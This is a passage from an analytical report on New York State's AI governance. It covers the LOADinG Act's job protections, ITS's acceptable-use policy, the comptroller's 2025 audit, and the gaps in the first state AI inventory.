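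Much of the brief's evidence for AI's benefits also concerns tools that help people do their own work. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose productivity rose 14% on average with an AI assistant, an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals spent on writing by roughly 40%, and a trial in which 20,000 British civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. Giving a caseworker such an assistant may not transfer any of her duties, although a cautious agency lawyer might worry that drafting is itself a duty. Its more relevant figure is an Alan Turing Institute estimate that 84% of the British central government's complex but repetitive transactions, about 143 million a year, are highly automatable. Automating those would often mean giving AI systems work that employees now do.

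New York is still giving its employees AI. In April 2026 Hochul announced that the state was extending AI training to its entire workforce of more than 100,000, according to NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence [AI] education and training now available* (2026). This is evidence against a general reluctance to use AI, but an agency could train all its employees and still quietly drop a plan to automate claims processing.

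The Manhattan Institute searched reported court decisions, rulings of the state's Public Employment Relations Board and public administrative records, and found no formal dispute under the law. It cautions that charges and grievances usually become public only once they are decided, often a year or more after filing. Its forecast that unions will use the law to delay or block AI projects is so far untested.

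### The Nassau County dispute

The closest thing to a test case arose outside the LOADinG Act. In September 2025, CSEA filed a charge with the Public Employment Relations Board against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office. The union alleged that the office, without negotiating first, had used automated systems for case-input work that union members had historically done, which cut their overtime. In October, CSEA held a "Rally Against the Bot."

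Nassau is a local employer, and the job protections did not yet cover county employees when CSEA filed its charge. The charge relied on collective bargaining law and the union's contract. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges this but argues that a similar charge filed today could also rely on the statute.

It could, but the union might not win. The law's example of partial displacement is a cut in "the hours of non-overtime work, wages, or employment benefits." CSEA could argue that lost overtime pay is a cut in wages, but that reading would leave the word "non-overtime" with very little effect. The bar on transferring existing duties would be a better argument because it does not depend on lost pay. Even then, the union would have to show that the software was an AI system with a direct impact on the public. A program that reads police reports and recommends charges would probably be covered,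 while one that copies case details from one form to another would probably fall under the exclusion for basic automation.

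## The first AI inventory and assessments of compliance

New York's technology office, ITS, issued a written policy on AI in state agencies, *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, on January 8, 2024, almost a year before Hochul signed the LOADinG Act. The policy still matters because it contains weaker versions of rules that the legislature later enacted and then repealed.

### ITS's policy

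ITS's policy bans "automated final decision systems." When an AI system helps with a decision that affects the public, agency staff have to oversee it and make the final decision. Agencies also have to assess the risks of each system, and a designated employee has to check periodically that it remains reliable, safe and fair. So although the amended law would let the Department of Labor deny unemployment claims based solely on a model's output, the policy would not. Neither would stop the department from using a fixed-rule program to deny claims, because the policy excludes "if this then that" systems.

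The policy is a much weaker guarantee than a statute. ITS can amend it at any time, and an agency with a business reason can request an exception. Agencies do not have to publish their risk assessments. They should correct bias when they find it, but they do not have to stop using the system. One of the policy's examples of acceptable use, a well-tested system that automates a process "with periodic auditing," also makes the ban on automated decisions less clear. An agency could read that as permission to check a sample of decisions after issuing them.

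The February 2025 amendment evidently draws on the policy. The policy's definition of AI is almost the same as the one in section 103-e, and both apply only to systems that could "directly impact the public." Under the policy, each agency decided, in consultation with ITS, whether a system met that test. The policy also provided for an inventory, which ITS would publish "to the extent practicable," but set no date.

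ITS's director, Dru Rai, told legislators on February 13, 2025 that guidance for the inventory would follow within weeks. In his written statement, *Testimony of Dru Rai* (2025), he said the concept was "now enshrined in law," although Hochul did not sign the amendment creating the inventory until the next day.

### The comptroller's audit

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the state's AI governance on April 3, 2025. The audit covered January 2019 through November 2024, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. That period ended a month before Hochul signed the original act, so the auditors compared agencies with ITS's policy. Their findings show where agencies started, not whether they have since complied with the law.

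The auditors examined the statewide policy and the use of AI at four agencies: the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the Department of Transportation, the corrections department and the Office for the Aging. According to DiNapoli's announcement, reposted in NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025), ITS knew little about what agencies were doing with AI. More than a year after promising an inventory, it did not have one. It learned of an AI system when an agency asked to buy something or wanted help, and it could not check whether agencies had assessed risks or supervised their systems. Its eight-page policy contained two sentences on managing bias. DiNapoli's main complaint, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025), was that agencies could decide for themselves what counted as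 responsible use.

The Office for the Aging gives older people a talking device meant to relieve loneliness. The device counted as AI under the policy, but agency officials were unsure whether it did. No human oversaw the device except the person using it. Officials said the vendor was responsible for the accuracy of the device's responses, but the contract did not include this responsibility. They also did not know whether the vendor could use recorded conversations to build other products. The agency pointed to surveys showing a 95% reduction in loneliness among users in 2023. That is a good reason to keep the program, but it does not resolve the auditors' questions about privacy and accuracy.

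The corrections department uses voice-recognition software to catch prisoners who make calls with someone else's identification number. Staff checked the software's alerts but kept no record of how often it identified the wrong person, Deputy Comptroller Tina Kim said in WRGB's *Comptroller: Agencies need better AI guidance, oversight*. Without those records, nobody could tell whether the errors fell more heavily on one group of prisoners.

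Kim thought the DMV had the best program of the four, with its own AI policies and procedures. But the DMV did not apply them to its facial recognition software because its own definition of AI left that software out, even though ITS's definition explicitly includes computer vision. At the Department of Transportation, the auditors could not determine whether the system they reviewed was AI. The vendor said it used AI for other clients but not in the version it ran for the department.

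The auditors concluded that none of the four agencies had periodically reviewed whether its AI systems were accurate and unbiased. The DMV disputed part of this, saying it had procedures for testing its document-checking system.

Four agencies are too few to show how common these failings were across the state. But the confusion over definitions is a bad sign for an inventory that relies on agencies to report their own systems, because officials will not report a system they do not think is AI. The auditors predicted that the coming inventory would not identify "all AI use cases."

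ITS said it was considering the audit's seven recommendations and preparing training materials. It had already revised its policy in March 2025 in response to the findings. The other agencies, including the DMV, accepted the recommendations. The DMV disagreed with most of the findings but was supposed to review its facial recognition software with ITS. In an op-ed reprinted in Finger Lakes Daily News' *DiNapoli: NY Needs Better Oversight of Government AI Systems*, DiNapoli welcomed the new law and the revised policy but called them "not enough." He promised to audit agencies' AI systems and proposed a bill for regular independent audits.

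### What the inventory contains

Agencies began reporting their systems to ITS in March 2025, and ITS published the inventory on December 30, the statutory deadline. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026), a New York Focus investigation, found that only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies were listed, with a total of 19 systems.

NY Open Data's catalog entry, *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025), describes the inventory as "comprehensive" and says it lists each system's agency, vendor, product and main AI capability, along with a description of its purpose and use. The vendor's name is a useful addition, since the law expressly requires only the purpose and uses. But the entry mentions no field for when an agency began using a system, whether anyone has tested it, or what employees do with its output.

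Zou describes eight of the 19 systems, several of which have been the subject of lawsuits or public controversy:

| Agency | System | Dispute over the product |
|---|---|---|
| Department of State | Google Translate, for translating forms | None reported |
| Office for the Aging | Companion robots for older people | None reported |
| DMV | A tool that verifies documents | None reported |
| DMV | A tool that translates forms | None reported |
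| Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Dataminr, a threat monitor | Criticism over surveillance of protesters |
| Department of Labor | Eightfold, which matches job seekers with jobs | Lawsuit over potentially illegal screening |
| Higher Education Services Corporation | AI-generated narration in instructional materials | Class action alleging voice theft |
| Office for People With Developmental Disabilities | Software that detects distracted driving | $4.25 million privacy settlement in 2025 |

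The inclusion of companion robots is a sign of progress, since the Office for the Aging had been unsure whether its device counted as AI. Google Translate is a more surprising entry. A mistranslated form can affect someone's rights, but translation is a mild use of AI compared with some that agencies left out. The Department of State seems to have read the law cautiously.

According to a note published with the inventory, it leaves out "back-office or purely internal AI tools." That mostly follows from the law, which covers only systems that may directly affect the public. A disclaimer adds that ITS has not "independently validated" what agencies reported. The law does not require validation, but it entitles ITS to any information it needs from an agency. ITS could have started by checking the systems that the comptroller had publicly described eight months earlier.

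Rai's written statement for a February 12, 2026 budget hearing, *Testimony of Dru Rai* (2026), presented the inventory as the state's first but did not mention its size. When legislators questioned him, he acknowledged that 19 systems seemed low, but he was not sure whether this was because some had been withheld for safety or privacy reasons. Zou reported that he guessed the list was "smaller than it should be." It is odd that he had to guess, because under the law his own office decides what to withhold.

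### The systems that are missing

If a system is missing from the inventory, an agency may have broken the law by failing to report it, but the system may also fall outside the definition, or ITS may have lawfully withheld it. The text from the New York State Senate lets ITS withhold "certain information." That wording fits removing a sensitive detail better than removing a whole system, though an agency could argue that even naming a police tool would reveal too much. ITS's guidelines let agencies ask it to withhold entire tools, and ITS has not said how many it withheld.

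The omission of the DMV's facial recognition software is the most likely breach. The DMV has used the software for more than 15 years to catch identity fraud by comparing license photographs. The law names computer vision as a kind of AI, and a match that leads to a fraud investigation would surely "meaningfully influence" a decision about an individual. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission, since the DMV had already discussed the software publicly in its dispute with the comptroller. The DMV probably still did not regard it as AI and never reported it, but ITS may instead have left it out after the DMV reported it. The DMV did not answer Zou's questions.

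The State Police are harder to judge. State contract records show that they and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services both use Dataminr, but the inventory lists only the division's use. A State Police spokesperson said the force uses Dataminr "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations," and that it follows ITS's policy. This could justify treating the two uses differently, because the definition depends on what an agency does with a system and not on the product, though not very convincingly if the notifications influence where officers go. The State Police have also invested heavily in other kinds of AI, yet they do not appear in the inventory. Neither they nor ITS would say whether the force reported several systems that ITS then withheld for law enforcement reasons, or reported nothing.

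The Office of Children and Family Services is also absent from the inventory, even though it has publicized a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers. In Zou's reading of the mandate, using a contractor should not exempt an agency. A better defense is that training software is an internal tool. If the software only listens to practice interviews and suggests better questions, it has no direct effect on any family. But if it scores real casework and supervisors act on the scores, it could influence both child welfare decisions and caseworkers' employment, which the law's definition lists. The agency did not comment and has not disclosed the details needed to determine whether the omission is a breach.

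The inventory does not list the chatbots that at least seven county social services departments use to handle calls, including calls about changes to SNAP food benefits. This is probably because the inventory covers state agencies' systems, and a county department is not ordinarily a state agency. However, Zou reports that the mandate reaches some local governments that work closely with state agencies, and ITS's 2024 policy applied to local governments when they used state technology. Onondaga County said it had not taken part in 2025 but would in the next round. The other six counties did not respond. Even if counties must report, a chatbot that only gives callers an office address would not meet the definition, though one that tells them whether they qualify for benefits might.

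Aaron Cagwin, spokesman for the Division of Criminal Justice Services, said ITS had determined that the division "did not employ any technology products that met the state's definition of AI." But the division runs a program called LETECH that pays for local police technology, including AI-powered license plate readers. Data from the devices feed into intelligence hubs that the division maintains. Hochul announced another $75 million for the program in July 2026. Cagwin said the division does not track its grant recipients' use of AI.

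The state can pay for an AI system and receive data from it without the system appearing on any list that the law requires. For example, a local police department that owns a license plate reader is not a state agency, and the lists that local governments must start publishing in December 2026 cover only employment tools.

Clara Langevin, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, blamed unclear guidance. She told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether to report software that prioritizes permit applications or flags cases for investigation. She is right about many such systems, but ambiguity does not explain the absence of facial recognition, which the law clearly covers.

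### Official replies and the June 2026 policy changes

ITS's spokesman, Scott Reif, told Zou that New York has "an extraordinary record" on safe and transparent AI. He said ITS had recently given agencies more documentation and training to improve their reports, but he provided no details. He also did not say how many agencies had submitted systems or which had to take part. Kassie White, a spokeswoman for Hochul, said the governor was committed to making sure agencies are open about AI that directly affects the public, but neither she nor Reif explained any of the omissions.

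In June 2026, ITS revised its policy again, changing the duty to report systems from "state entities" to "state agencies." ITS has not clarified whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority must report. The new wording may change little, because section 103-e has always referred to state agencies, and the 2024 policy only encouraged public authorities to follow it.

The other reported change is more worrying. ITS removed a provision that would have required certain agencies, including the Department of Labor, to do their risk assessments jointly with ITS. Agencies now do them largely on their own. The comptroller had criticized ITS for having no way to check these assessments, and the change leaves it with even less insight into them.

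At the February hearing, Gonzalez asked Rai how ITS was managing the risks of Eightfold, a job-matching platform used by the Department of Labor, whose maker is being sued. "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk," he replied. The department said it had completed a risk assessment to make sure Eightfold complied with the state's policy. It did not say whether it had taken extra precautions because of the lawsuit, or whether ITS had given it any direction. Rai's position has some merit, because the department knows its own programs better than ITS does. But an agency that has already bought a product has a reason to conclude that it is safe, and under the current policy that agency may be the only one to assess it.

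Agencies had to report their systems for the second inventory by October 31, 2026, and ITS must publish it by December 30. The DMV's entries will be a good test of whether the extra training worked.

### Did Hochul weaken the law?

Gonzalez told Zou that the thin inventory did not surprise her, and she blamed Hochul for weakening the transparency rules that lawmakers had proposed. Zou's article mistakenly attributes the state's power to redact details from the public inventory to the version Hochul signed in late 2024. Both the inventory and ITS's power to withhold details from it came with the February 2025 amendment, which Gonzalez herself sponsored.

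Gonzalez's sponsorship does not refute the broader charge, since refusing the amendment might have left her with no law. The amendment did remove the published impact assessments, which would have given the public much more information than the inventory does. The negotiations were private, so it is impossible to say which changes Hochul demanded and which Gonzalez accepted willingly.

ITS had promised an inventory in its 2024 policy without a deadline, and the amendment made it a duty with a yearly deadline, so the inventory is a poor example of the amendment weakening the law. There is also no evidence yet that the inventory is so short because of the power to withhold information. Under-reporting by agencies could fully explain its length.

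The disclosures that the amendment repealed might have revealed more systems. Under the 2024 act's broader definition, the DMV could not have avoided disclosure by arguing that facial recognition is not AI. But those disclosures would have gone only to the legislature, with no office assigned to check them. The DMV could also have redacted parts of a published impact assessment under the exception for fraud detection.

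### The agencies' lists of employment tools

Agencies also had to post their first lists of employment tools online by December 30, 2025. The law does not require ITS or anyone else to collect the lists, so it does not produce an official count. Counting the tools would require searching roughly 100 websites.

The hiring platform Eightfold is an example of a tool that could easily be left out of both disclosures. The definition of an employment tool in the amendment printed by the New York State Senate is not expressly limited to tools used on an agency's own staff. But the Department of Labor uses Eightfold to match members of the public with employers, who then make their own hiring decisions, so the department could reasonably argue that Eightfold does not "materially automate or replace" any decision about employment. The inventory still included Eightfold because it also covers systems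 that only make recommendations.

### Other governments' inventories

California's inventory did worse than New York's on the riskiest systems. According to Zou, the state reported no high-risk use of AI by its agencies in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs. This suggests that a narrower category does not help much if agencies can still decide that their own systems fall outside it.

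Gonzalez and Langevin both consider the federal inventory more successful than New York's. Federal agencies must determine whether each use of AI could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety, and the systems then go through a multi-stage review. Agencies make the first judgment about their own systems, as they do in New York, so the later review is probably the more important difference. Langevin also wants New York to adopt a clearer definition, set out specific procedures and write guidance for each sector. Guidance for law enforcement could state whether facial recognition and threat monitors belong in the inventory.

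New York City has been inventorying its tools for longer. Its fourth annual report on algorithmic tools, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35: Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 2025 and includes a record number of agencies and tools. The city's technology office breaks the legal definition of a reportable tool into three criteria and gives agencies guidance each year. Some of the growth may come from better reporting and some from agencies using more software. In August 2026, however, DiNapoli found that the city had only partially carried out the recommendations from his 2023 audit of its AI governance, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).
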